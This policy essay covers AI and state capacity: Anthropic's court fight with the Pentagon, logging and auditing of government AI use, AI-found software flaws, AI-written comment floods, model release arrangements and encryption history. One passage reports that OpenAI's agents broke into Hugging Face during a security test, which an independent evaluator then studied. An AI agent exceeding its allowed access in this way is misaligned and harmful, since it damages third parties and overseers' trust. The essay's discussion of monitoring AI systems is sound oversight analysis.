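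Because two laws were involved, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company, which it blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also cited an email about a new contract, in which a Pentagon official told Anthropic "we are very close here". The official sent it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

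The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

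The label therefore still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

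Anthropic's dispute with the government worked unusually well as a test of oversight that relies on injured parties to raise the alarm. Anthropic knew it had been harmed, could prove what had happened and had expensive lawyers. In Washington, 149 former judges filed briefs in its support, as did OpenAI and Google employees acting for themselves. Even so, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, and the two courts disagree about why the government acted. A person wrongly put on a watchlist by an AI system would have none of Anthropic's advantages.

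### Whether firms should set limits

Critics of Anthropic question its authority. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that elected legislators should decide what is allowed, and that nobody elected Amodei or can hold him to account. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the same case in *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That’s a problem*. The appeals court's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance such risks. If companies could overrule elected governments on matters of war, voters would lose power, whatever they thought of this company's principles. A company could also set limits that served its investors.

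Anthropic's defenders reply that elected legislators hadn't decided. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* makes this argument in its title. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) remarked that Congress was absent from the affair. Forethought points out that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon could withdraw it at any time. No rule deals specifically with general-purpose AI in the military. With so few legal limits, "all lawful uses" would allow a great deal, including buying Americans' location data from brokers for domestic surveillance.

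Lin's ruling shows how both sides can be partly right. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier, but she struck down the attempt to punish the company by cutting off its other customers. On this view, a supplier may refuse to sell, as any business may, but it can't block what a government does, so refusal is a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

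When a company refuses a government request, the public at least learns that the government asked. The contracts are secret, so few outsiders would have known that the Pentagon wanted the two bans removed if Anthropic had quietly agreed. A government that can ruin a supplier for speaking up can also keep such requests hidden. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and the two court rulings leave that unsettled.

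### What the supplier can't see

Anthropic had no technical way to monitor or enforce even the bans it fought for. Once the Pentagon has a model, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports.

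These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company with no access to a model can't sabotage it in the middle of a battle. They also mean Anthropic couldn't have enforced its own terms. The only limit that goes with the model into a classified network is what it was trained to refuse, so the argument over law-following AI matters more for military systems than the wording of a contract.

Companies can also withhold evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had yet to release the relevant logs. METR, an independent evaluator, was able to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and its "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) reports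 how many joined the attack and what seemed to motivate them. Congress was asking for the material needed for this kind of analysis.

### Logs as federal records

Forethought wants logs of the government's AI use to count as federal records. Agencies may not destroy such records without permission from the national archives, and people can request them under freedom of information law unless an exemption applies. Classified logs would stay secret from the public, but a court or committee with clearance could still demand them years later.

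Officials could get around this by working somewhere that keeps no records. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat with some messages set to delete themselves. The public learned of the chat because one of the officials had added a journalist by mistake. To avoid leaving a log, an official could likewise open a private account with an AI company or run an open-weight model on a laptop.

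An overseer can test a logging rule by picking 100 arrests, military strikes or refused benefits and asking for the log behind each. If ten logs are missing, the rule is failing, and if the missing ones cluster in one office, somebody there may be hiding something. Counting the logs an agency hands over would not reveal these gaps, because the agency decides which ones to hand over.

### Auditors with the same models

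An auditor with access to the model an agency used can rerun a decision and check whether changing a name or address alters the result. A weaker model would sometimes be enough for this work, but to judge whether a frontier model had planned an illegal cyber operation, the auditor needs help at least as capable as that model.

Oversight bodies also need access to AI that doesn't depend on the executive. Anthropic's 2025 deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government ran through the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, that agency suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform at once. A legislature that buys through the executive risks losing its tools whenever the executive has a dispute with a supplier. The White House also hasn't published its framework for early access to models,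 so outsiders can't tell whether Congress's auditors get any access during the head start that agencies can have.

The remedy of giving auditors the same AI models as the agencies they oversee would be failing if auditors received each model months after the agencies did, or received it without the instructions and data the agencies had used with it. Staffing is a cruder warning sign. Forethought wants the US Government Accountability Office to do more auditing of AI in national security, but the latest budget figures show fewer staff for all of its work.

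### AI that reads the logs

In the earlier example of targeted abuse, 50 of 10 million decisions were unlawful. If an AI reader flagged 90 per cent of the unlawful decisions and 1 per cent of the lawful ones, it would produce 45 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Auditors who could check 2,000 of these flags would have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one unlawful decision, compared with 1 per cent if they checked 2,000 decisions at random. If the AI wrongly flagged only one lawful decision in 5,000, the total would fall to about 2,045 flags, and the auditors could check nearly all of them and find most of the unlawful decisions.

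The gain is large even if the AI reader is not very good, as long as the log it reads is accurate. A reader built on the same model as the system it watches may share that system's blind spots, so overseers should use another developer's model where they can. They should also plant fake violations, as airports send testers through security with dummy weapons, and count how many the reader catches. A falling catch rate would show that the reader is failing, while flags left unread for months would show that the staff are failing to follow up, as happened at the tax department that neglected its model's warnings about fraudulent firms.

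### People who can tell legislators

Logs don't record what officials say to each other in person, so oversight will still need people who report what they hear. American intelligence staff can already take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who passes it on to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president urgent and credible. The acting head of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks, and Trump fired the inspector general the following spring. Forethought proposes letting national security staff go directly to Congress, which would remove the step that delayed that complaint.

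A direct channel to legislators also has to work for contractors and for engineers at AI companies, who may understand a system better than any official. Legislators would need staff with the clearance and technical knowledge to judge what they hear. Automation would gradually weaken the channel, since an agency with 40 employees has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 4,000.

A low number of complaints could mean that staff are behaving well or that they are afraid to report misconduct. A better sign is where scandals first appear. If they keep reaching newspapers before they reach an oversight committee, staff don't trust the official channel. Much of that distrust will come from what happened to earlier whistleblowers' careers.

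### OpenAI's offer to the overseers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a programme for the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI in national security. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI credits over the following year. The company also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including the system's inputs and outputs and the other software it used. The overseers would keep control of the evidence and findings, and OpenAI says it is not its role to judge the government.

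The idea is sound, and the tools would meet a real need. As the announcement rightly says, small teams using paper-era methods can't review systems that run at machine speed. But the funding is small, and would add only about half of 1 per cent to GAO's budget if all of it went there. Some of it is also credit for OpenAI's own products, so the programme also markets those products to legislatures and auditors.

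OpenAI's conflict of interest goes beyond sales. It supplies the Pentagon, so an auditor using its tools may be examining decisions its models helped make, and a finding that a model had misled an officer would embarrass OpenAI. The company partly addresses this by promising tools that work with other companies' models "where feasible", and an overseer could insist on this compatibility before accepting OpenAI's help.

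OpenAI says it will judge the programme by whether reviewers can do their work better and whether the public has stronger reasons for trust. Both are hard to measure, and a company could easily claim success on them. A stricter test is whether, by August 2027, the programme has helped at least one oversight body find a fault it would otherwise have missed, preferably in a system built on an OpenAI model. The tools should also keep working after the credits run out, and on a rival's model.

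## Testing whether wide access would weaken the state

Wide access to advanced AI could leave the state unable to do its job in four ways. Private groups could cause harm that police can't prevent, hide their income and conduct, flood public offices with filings, or offer services so much better than the state's that people stop relying on it. Researchers have counted software attacks and fake filings, but the claims that AI will help people hide income or lead them to abandon public services rest mostly on argument.

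### Attacks that police can't prevent

Police stop few burglaries in progress. They rely on the threat of arrest to deter burglars, but that threat has little effect on a hacker in another country. If AI gives many more people a skilled hacker's abilities, the state has to depend less on deterrence and more on secure software.

The best numbers are for software flaws. Each publicly reported flaw can receive an entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. Both counts exceeded earlier forecasts for the full year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000, and a September projection was 96,000. A VulnCheck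 researcher attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. The mid-year forecasters also credited changes in how organisations report flaws, so the rise doesn't mean that software became twice as bad.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3 per cent.

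Attackers can use more flaws even as the share they use falls, because the total number of flaws is growing fast. If those rates held for full years, attackers would have used about 900 flaws in 2025 and 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Google counts more narrowly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company found attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a pace about two-thirds faster.

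Defenders also have little time to react. In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Google's researchers think criminals may find it easier to have AI compare the old and repaired versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed than to discover new flaws themselves.

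Software flaws are being found faster than they are repaired. Anthropic uses its models to examine open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 repaired out of 5,087 reported, or 12 per cent, which still leaves about seven in eight open. The dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so each has an interest in its own figure.

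The bottleneck is the people who check the flaws. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 per cent of those to be real, but maintainers can be harder to convince. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck also found a growing number of duplicates in the ledger. It takes them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports are pending, and some of those people could be criminals.

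These numbers are less frightening for a public office than they look. Suppose a town hall's software contains 500 of the year's 100,000 flaws. If the usual share holds, attackers will use about seven of them. A technician who knows which seven has to make an urgent repair about every seven weeks, while one who doesn't know faces about ten possible emergencies a week. The town's safety therefore depends heavily on somebody sorting the flaws, and the American agency that used to sort all of them has stopped trying to.

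### Floods of filings

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public database that adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would do this only for entries that met certain criteria. Its staff had processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog had still grown. One of its computer scientists told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

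NIST does not name AI as the cause, and its backlog began in early 2024. It still prioritizes flaws that attackers are already using, so the town hall should hear about most of its seven flaws, though often after an attack on someone else.

A modest increase in filings can overwhelm an office with little spare capacity. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month and can process 1,100, so it has no lasting queue. If claims rise by a fifth, to 1,200, the queue grows by 100 a month, and after two years a new claimant waits more than two months. The queue keeps growing until the office works faster or people give up.

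People could flood an agency with fake comments before language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry was behind about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a 19-year-old student on the opposite side sent another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

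The Pew Research Center found that only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, which made the campaigns easy to spot. AI removes that clue because it can word every comment differently and add a local detail to each.

Something like this may have happened in southern California. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the comments could have decided the outcome, but the vote count doesn't show what persuaded each member. Environmental groups want officials to investigate whether the opposition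 was largely fake, according to Canary Media.

A flood of this kind weakens the state differently from a ransomware attack. The board still had the power to pass its rule, but it lacked a reliable way to tell how many residents objected, and an organised industry may have used that weakness to get the decision it wanted.

Courts and complaint offices face a harder problem, because many of the extra filings are genuine. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes how Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases and then received a growing number of cases prepared with AI. It also cites a 2025 estimate that a fifth of submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau involved AI assistance. Some of these people probably couldn't have written an effective complaint alone. Legislators who rely on citizens to report problems should welcome such complaints, even if they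 lengthen the queue.

The approval rate helps distinguish genuine need from spam. If a benefits office used to approve 600 of 1,000 claims and now approves 1,200 of 2,000, the new claimants were entitled to the money and the old form was keeping them out. If it approves 620 of 2,000, most of the increase is spam. A fee or an identity check would reduce the spam, but it would also put off poor claimants and people with reason to stay anonymous.

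### Hidden income and abandoned services

Tax data show where AI might help people hide income. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that Americans misreport about 1 per cent of income when an employer reports their wages and withholds the tax. They misreport about 55 per cent when hardly anybody else reports it, as with cash payments to a builder. A nurse with a capable AI accountant still can't hide her salary, because the hospital reports it to the IRS. AI could help the builder more, for example by writing plausible invoices from companies that exist only on paper.

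So the danger is greatest for a state with few large employers and banks to report on its taxpayers. Nobody knows how large the danger is, because successful concealment leaves little trace. Bullock and colleagues give reasons to expect more concealment but don't estimate how much. Their example of a model that identified fictitious firms also suggests that tax offices could gain from AI as much as tax cheats do, if somebody acts on the warnings.

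The evidence on replacing public services comes mainly from older technologies. Americans sent 103.7 billion pieces of first-class mail in 2001 and about 46 billion in 2023, largely because email and online payments had replaced letters, but the American state kept working. Replacement does more harm when it draws away the people who would otherwise have demanded a better public service. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes such a case in Nigeria, where the public railway performed badly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks instead of complaining, and public money covered its losses.

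AI tutors and private arbitration services could have the same effect on state schools and courts, especially if the families who left also voted against funding them. This is a conjecture, but there is better evidence that poor public services drive people away from politics even when they have no alternative to those services. Pahlka (2024), an essay on AI and state capacity, cites the political scientist Joe Soss, who showed in the 1990s that taking part in means-tested benefit programmes made people significantly less likely to vote, because they judged the whole government by the welfare office.

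### Why agencies adopt AI slowly, then too fast

An office can cope with a flood if it gets faster tools soon enough. Vaintrob calls the delay in getting them the AI adoption gap. Shortages of engineers, money and modern computers cause some of the delay, but Pahlka explains how sensible rules add to it. A federal law on information security gives agencies a list of about 300 measures, from which engineers are supposed to choose the relevant ones. In practice, managers at several levels have to approve each system, and few of them can judge which measures matter, so the engineers have to apply all 300. Pahlka calls this the "cascade of rigidity". It adds months or years and takes time away from testing that would have made the system safer.

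The same habit affects hiring. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer couldn't match his CV to the job description and rejected him. When the team stepped in, he was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years and then try again. More senior officials had to intervene several times before he was hired.

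Pahlka expected President Biden's 2023 order on AI to have a similar effect, since it required public consultation and a way for people to opt out of AI systems. Opting out would make little sense for systems like the machines the Postal Service has used to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Federal rules that go through public comment take four years on average, and a new AI tool would be long out of date by then. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the layers of approval that Pahlka describes don't depend on it.

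Government use of AI has grown since Vaintrob gathered figures in early 2025. A July 2025 Government Accountability Office report counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. That August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal executive agencies for $1 each for a year, so price was hardly an obstacle for a time. Neither the count nor the price measures whether agencies now process disability claims any faster.

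The adoption gap could also change who holds power. An agency without its own experts can't easily judge what a supplier tells it or compare rival products, so the supplier gains influence. Vaintrob adds that power could shift inside the government, because offices that use AI well can take on more work and gradually replace those that don't. If the military and the police adopt AI first, the state could become better at coercion while its public services decline.

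Slow adoption also makes a sudden rush more likely. After a scandal or crisis, ministers may order agencies to catch up within weeks. Agencies would then have fewer experts, less time to test, and perhaps fewer suppliers to bargain with. The systems would also be more capable and do more damage if they failed. Vaintrob therefore thinks steady adoption is safer than waiting.

DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, provided a small preview in 2025. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had quickly built an AI tool to pick Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only the opening pages of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. Officials said that staff reviewed the results, but people miss errors when they check a long list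 in a hurry.

Vaintrob recommends keeping teams of AI experts ready to join the government in an emergency, and a short list of safeguards that agencies could keep even then. The proposal to prepare private or foreign substitutes for key public functions is riskier. A good substitute could save lives if an agency collapsed, but it might also draw people and money away from the agency beforehand and help cause the collapse.

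### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Software attacks are frequent and usually do limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered much rarer and worse attacks. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A real nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few groups can make.

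Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police have little ability to prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would welcome mass destruction. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

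A rough calculation shows why he favours very strong policing. Suppose a black-ball technology reaches a million people, and each of them has a one in 10 million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 63 per cent. Police who stopped nine attempts in ten would lower it to about 10 per cent, but the chance over a century would still be 63 per cent. To keep the risk over a century near 1 per cent, they would have to stop 999 attempts in every 1,000, far more than ordinary policing can.

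Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in before anyone can act. He thinks a black ball might make such a system necessary, but he doesn't propose building it today. He admits that preparing it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on, and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could see the data.

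Defenders have used the same tools to find tens of thousands of possible software flaws before attackers did, which is some reason to doubt that spreading a capability always favours attackers. But an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine, whereas a maintainer can repair a program in an afternoon. So a person could reasonably reject Bostrom's hypothesis for hacking and still take it seriously for biology.

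Total surveillance could itself be a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments lost strength partly because their people could see freer and richer countries abroad. A worldwide surveillance system would leave no such countries. If the system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling under a despot's permanent control, the chance over a century would be 39 per cent. That is less than the 63 per cent chance of catastrophe the system was meant to prevent, but both figures come from invented inputs, and small changes to those inputs would make despotism the larger risk.

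Governments can also control scarce ingredients without watching everybody. International inspectors track uranium, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check requests for known dangerous sequences. Bostrom himself argues for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made this his main recommendation in *My techno-optimism* (2023) because it doesn't need a central authority. Better vaccines and secure software would lower the risk each person poses, whereas surveillance leaves the danger in place and depends on officials catching nearly everyone. But nobody can be sure that these protections will arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop.

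### How fear of disorder leads to despotic powers

Governments can gain extraordinary powers in response to threats far smaller than a technology that could destroy civilisation. On 26 March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 62 people, the most in one day since the civil war ended in 1992. The next day the legislature approved a state of emergency that suspended several rights, including the right to a lawyer on arrest, and it has renewed it month after month. By 2025 the police and army had arrested more than 80,000 people, over 1 per cent of the population, and human rights groups had documented many arrests of innocent people.

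The official murder rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to below 2 in 2024. Most of the fall came before the emergency, but daily life changed greatly for people whom gangs had been extorting. In February 2024 President Nayib Bukele won about 85 per cent of the vote, although the constitution had long barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. In July 2025 his party's legislators abolished term limits.

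In the most worrying combination of the two risks, private groups overpower a weak state, frightened citizens support a leader who promises order, and the leader keeps the new powers after order returns. None of this requires AI. But an emergency that relies on soldiers is expensive, which gives a government some reason to end it. Once software does the surveillance, keeping emergency powers costs little. A government that lags behind its citizens in AI could therefore become far stronger than them within a few years, particularly if it rushes to adopt AI during the emergency.

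Despotism can also lead to disorder. Muammar Gaddafi kept Libya's regular army weak so that it couldn't overthrow him, and left the country with few independent organisations. When he fell in 2011, armed groups divided the country among themselves because neither the state nor society was ready to replace his personal rule.

### When a stronger society makes the state grow

Acemoglu and Robinson's Red Queen effect gives more reason for hope about wide access, because a state about as strong as its citizens responds to their gains by building more capacity. A state already much weaker than its citizens may collapse instead.

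The United States went through something similar in the early 1930s, when fast cars and submachine guns helped bank robbers escape county sheriffs by crossing state lines. In 1934 Congress made robbing a national bank a federal crime and let agents of what became the FBI carry guns and make arrests. Within about two years most of the famous robbers were dead or in prison. The FBI later used its growing power to wiretap Martin Luther King and disrupt lawful political groups. A Senate investigation exposed this in 1975 and new limits followed, so American society did restrain the stronger state, but only after four decades.

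Haiti's state could not grow in this way. Its police had fewer than 15,000 officers for more than 11 million people when heavily armed gangs expanded after President Jovenel Moïse was assassinated in 2021. By early 2025, UN officials estimated that the gangs controlled about 85 per cent of the capital. Weapons had spread in both Haiti and the United States, but the US government could raise taxes, hire agents and pass laws that people obeyed. On this reading, wide access to AI mainly threatens states that are already weak or too rigid to adapt. Wide access would also help weak states adopt AI, so restricting access to protect them could keep them weak.

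The theory is less reassuring if the new power goes mainly to groups that do not push the state to do more. A tenants' association with good AI may demand better housing inspections, which would make the state more capable. A ransomware gang makes no such demands, so the state becomes more capable only if the gang's victims can organise and press for protection. An industry that floods a regulator with submissions may want it to do less. If AI strengthens gangs and lobbyists much more than ordinary citizens, the state loses authority without the pressure that would make it rebuild.

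An observer can judge an agency by comparing how fast its workload and its output are growing. In 2025 NIST's output was 45 per cent above its previous record, but in 2026 the number of published flaws more than doubled. No agency can keep up with that kind of growth for long without new methods, and NIST says it is developing automated ones. Meanwhile it chose which flaws to drop and told the public. That is a better sign than an agency handling cases in the order they arrive, which leaves urgent ones waiting behind trivial ones.

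The most useful sign with emergency powers is whether they lapse unless a legislature votes to renew them. Powers that lapse this way are safer than ones that last until repealed, but El Salvador's legislature has voted for renewal every month. An expiry date protects citizens only if legislators could lose their seats for voting to renew.

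## Choosing who gets access and on what terms

When a new AI model can be used for hacking, a town hall wants criminals to get it as late as possible, while a reporter investigating the town's police wants access on the same day as the police. Whoever decides how to release the model has to make somebody wait, and can do so through five main arrangements.

### Five ways to release a model

Under a government-first arrangement, such as the American order of June 2026, officials get a model weeks before anyone else. The benefit goes mostly to specialists in a few security agencies, because most public offices need far longer than a month to put a model to work. The specialists can test it against classified knowledge of real weapons and attacks, and repair public systems before criminals have the same tool. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from 2025,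 adds that fewer holders of a powerful system means fewer chances of misuse, though it accepts that government control could concentrate power in dangerous hands. The arrangement fails if an agency spends the month breaking into networks instead of testing, or if the waiting period keeps growing. Outsiders could detect a growing wait from a list of how many days each model was held and how often officials asked for longer.

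A company can instead give access first to the people who repair software, such as security firms, banks and the maintainers of widely used programs. They get a head start of a month or two, and everyone who relies on their software benefits afterwards. Somebody has to choose these partners, and in June 2026 it was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that his letter opened Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and lifted the licence requirement for organisations it named. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban he was easing had also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. Repairs also create a risk, because attackers can learn from a published fix, as Lee (2026) showed with Firefox in *Open-weight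 AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Warning signs would be a low share of flaws repaired by the end of the head start, and a partner list with many large banks and hardly any hospitals.

If a company opens a model to all its customers at the same time, nobody gets a head start, and no official or executive decides who deserves one. A tenants' association gets the same tool as the housing ministry, and the company can still watch for misuse and cut people off. But attackers also get access at the same time as defenders, and an attacker needs only one of the many security flaws that defenders have to fix. A shrinking gap between a flaw's publication and the first attack on it is the sign that this approach is failing.

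Open weights give a model to anyone with the hardware to run it, permanently. A government can't order the developer to switch it off, and the developer can't see what a reporter asks it. This also means developers lose control once they publish, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. By the time harm was visible, it would be too late to withdraw the model, so it is more useful to test before release what attackers could do with it that they can't do with models they can already download. In October 2026, a wave of critical software flaws, which some people called Black October, led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing the internet,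 but he expected the rise in flaws to take a long time to level off.

The fifth arrangement gives courts, auditors and legislative committees each model on the day the executive gets it. They benefit as long as they have staff who can use it. Because a few hundred vetted users add little to the danger of attacks, this arrangement adds the least risk of the five while protecting the institutions that check the state. It does nothing to slow criminals, however, so it has to accompany one of the other four. It fails if auditors receive the model without the agency's data and logs, and the failure is easy to miss. The sign is an oversight body that has found nothing after a year of access.

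| Arrangement | Who gains, and for how long | Danger to the checks on the state | Danger to the state itself | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government first | Security agencies, for one to three months | Highest, since nobody outside can match or examine what they do | Low while the lead lasts | Waits get longer and officials don't explain why |
| Chosen defenders first | Partner firms, for one to three months | Moderate, because officials may influence the list | Low if partners repair quickly | Few repairs, or a list that favours friends |
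| Everyone at once | All customers, with no lead for anyone | Low, though agencies still have more data and money | Moderate, and higher where the state is weak | Attacks follow publication more quickly |
| Open weights | Anyone with hardware, permanently | Lowest, because nobody can withdraw the model | Highest, because users can strip out safeguards | Attackers switch to the new model within weeks |
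| Equal access for oversight bodies | Auditors, courts and legislators, while they have staff | Lower than under the same release without it | Unchanged | Models arrive late, or without data |

### What happened with encryption

The US government has tried to restrict access to powerful software before. For most of the twentieth century, strong encryption belonged to armies and spies, and the NSA was years ahead of everybody else. By the mid-1970s it knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method for attacking ciphers that university researchers didn't publish until 1990.

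American law treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Foreign users of the Netscape browser relied on keys of this length to protect their credit card details, and the NSA could presumably break such keys much faster.

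In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would scramble phone calls with an 80-bit key, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, with two agencies holding half each. Police with legal authority could ask for both halves. Splitting the key was meant to be a check, but both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

The design also had a flaw. Each call carried a block of data that police could use to identify the chip, and a 16-bit checksum was used to check that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, or 42 minutes. With a fake block, the call stayed encrypted but police who intercepted it couldn't find the key. AT&T sold few of the phones, mostly to the government.

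Meanwhile, strong encryption spread without government permission. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because exporting books was legal. In 1999 a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by William Reinsch, the former head of US export controls, lists encryption among the technologies for which strict controls pushed buyers towards other suppliers. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most consumer encryption, with keys of any length, after one review.

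The state kept its ability to police as encryption spread, though officials had warned that encryption would cripple the police. American judges authorised about 3,600 wiretaps in 2013. State investigators met encryption in 41 wiretaps that year and failed to break it in nine. The problem grew once phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default, but the FBI overstated it. The bureau said it had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted that it had miscounted. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police also found ways around encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch officers hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and Europol later connected the operation to more than 6,500 arrests. America's violent crime rate was over a quarter lower in 2014 than in 2000, but crime falls for many reasons, so this doesn't show that encryption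 did no harm.

Citizens got private messages and safe online shopping, though less privacy than campaigners had hoped for. Snowden's documents showed in 2013 that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken encryption products and standards, an aim the government had failed to achieve publicly. The weak keys that the export rule had meant for foreigners also still put Americans at risk fifteen years after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers found that more than a third of web servers with trusted certificates still accepted these keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

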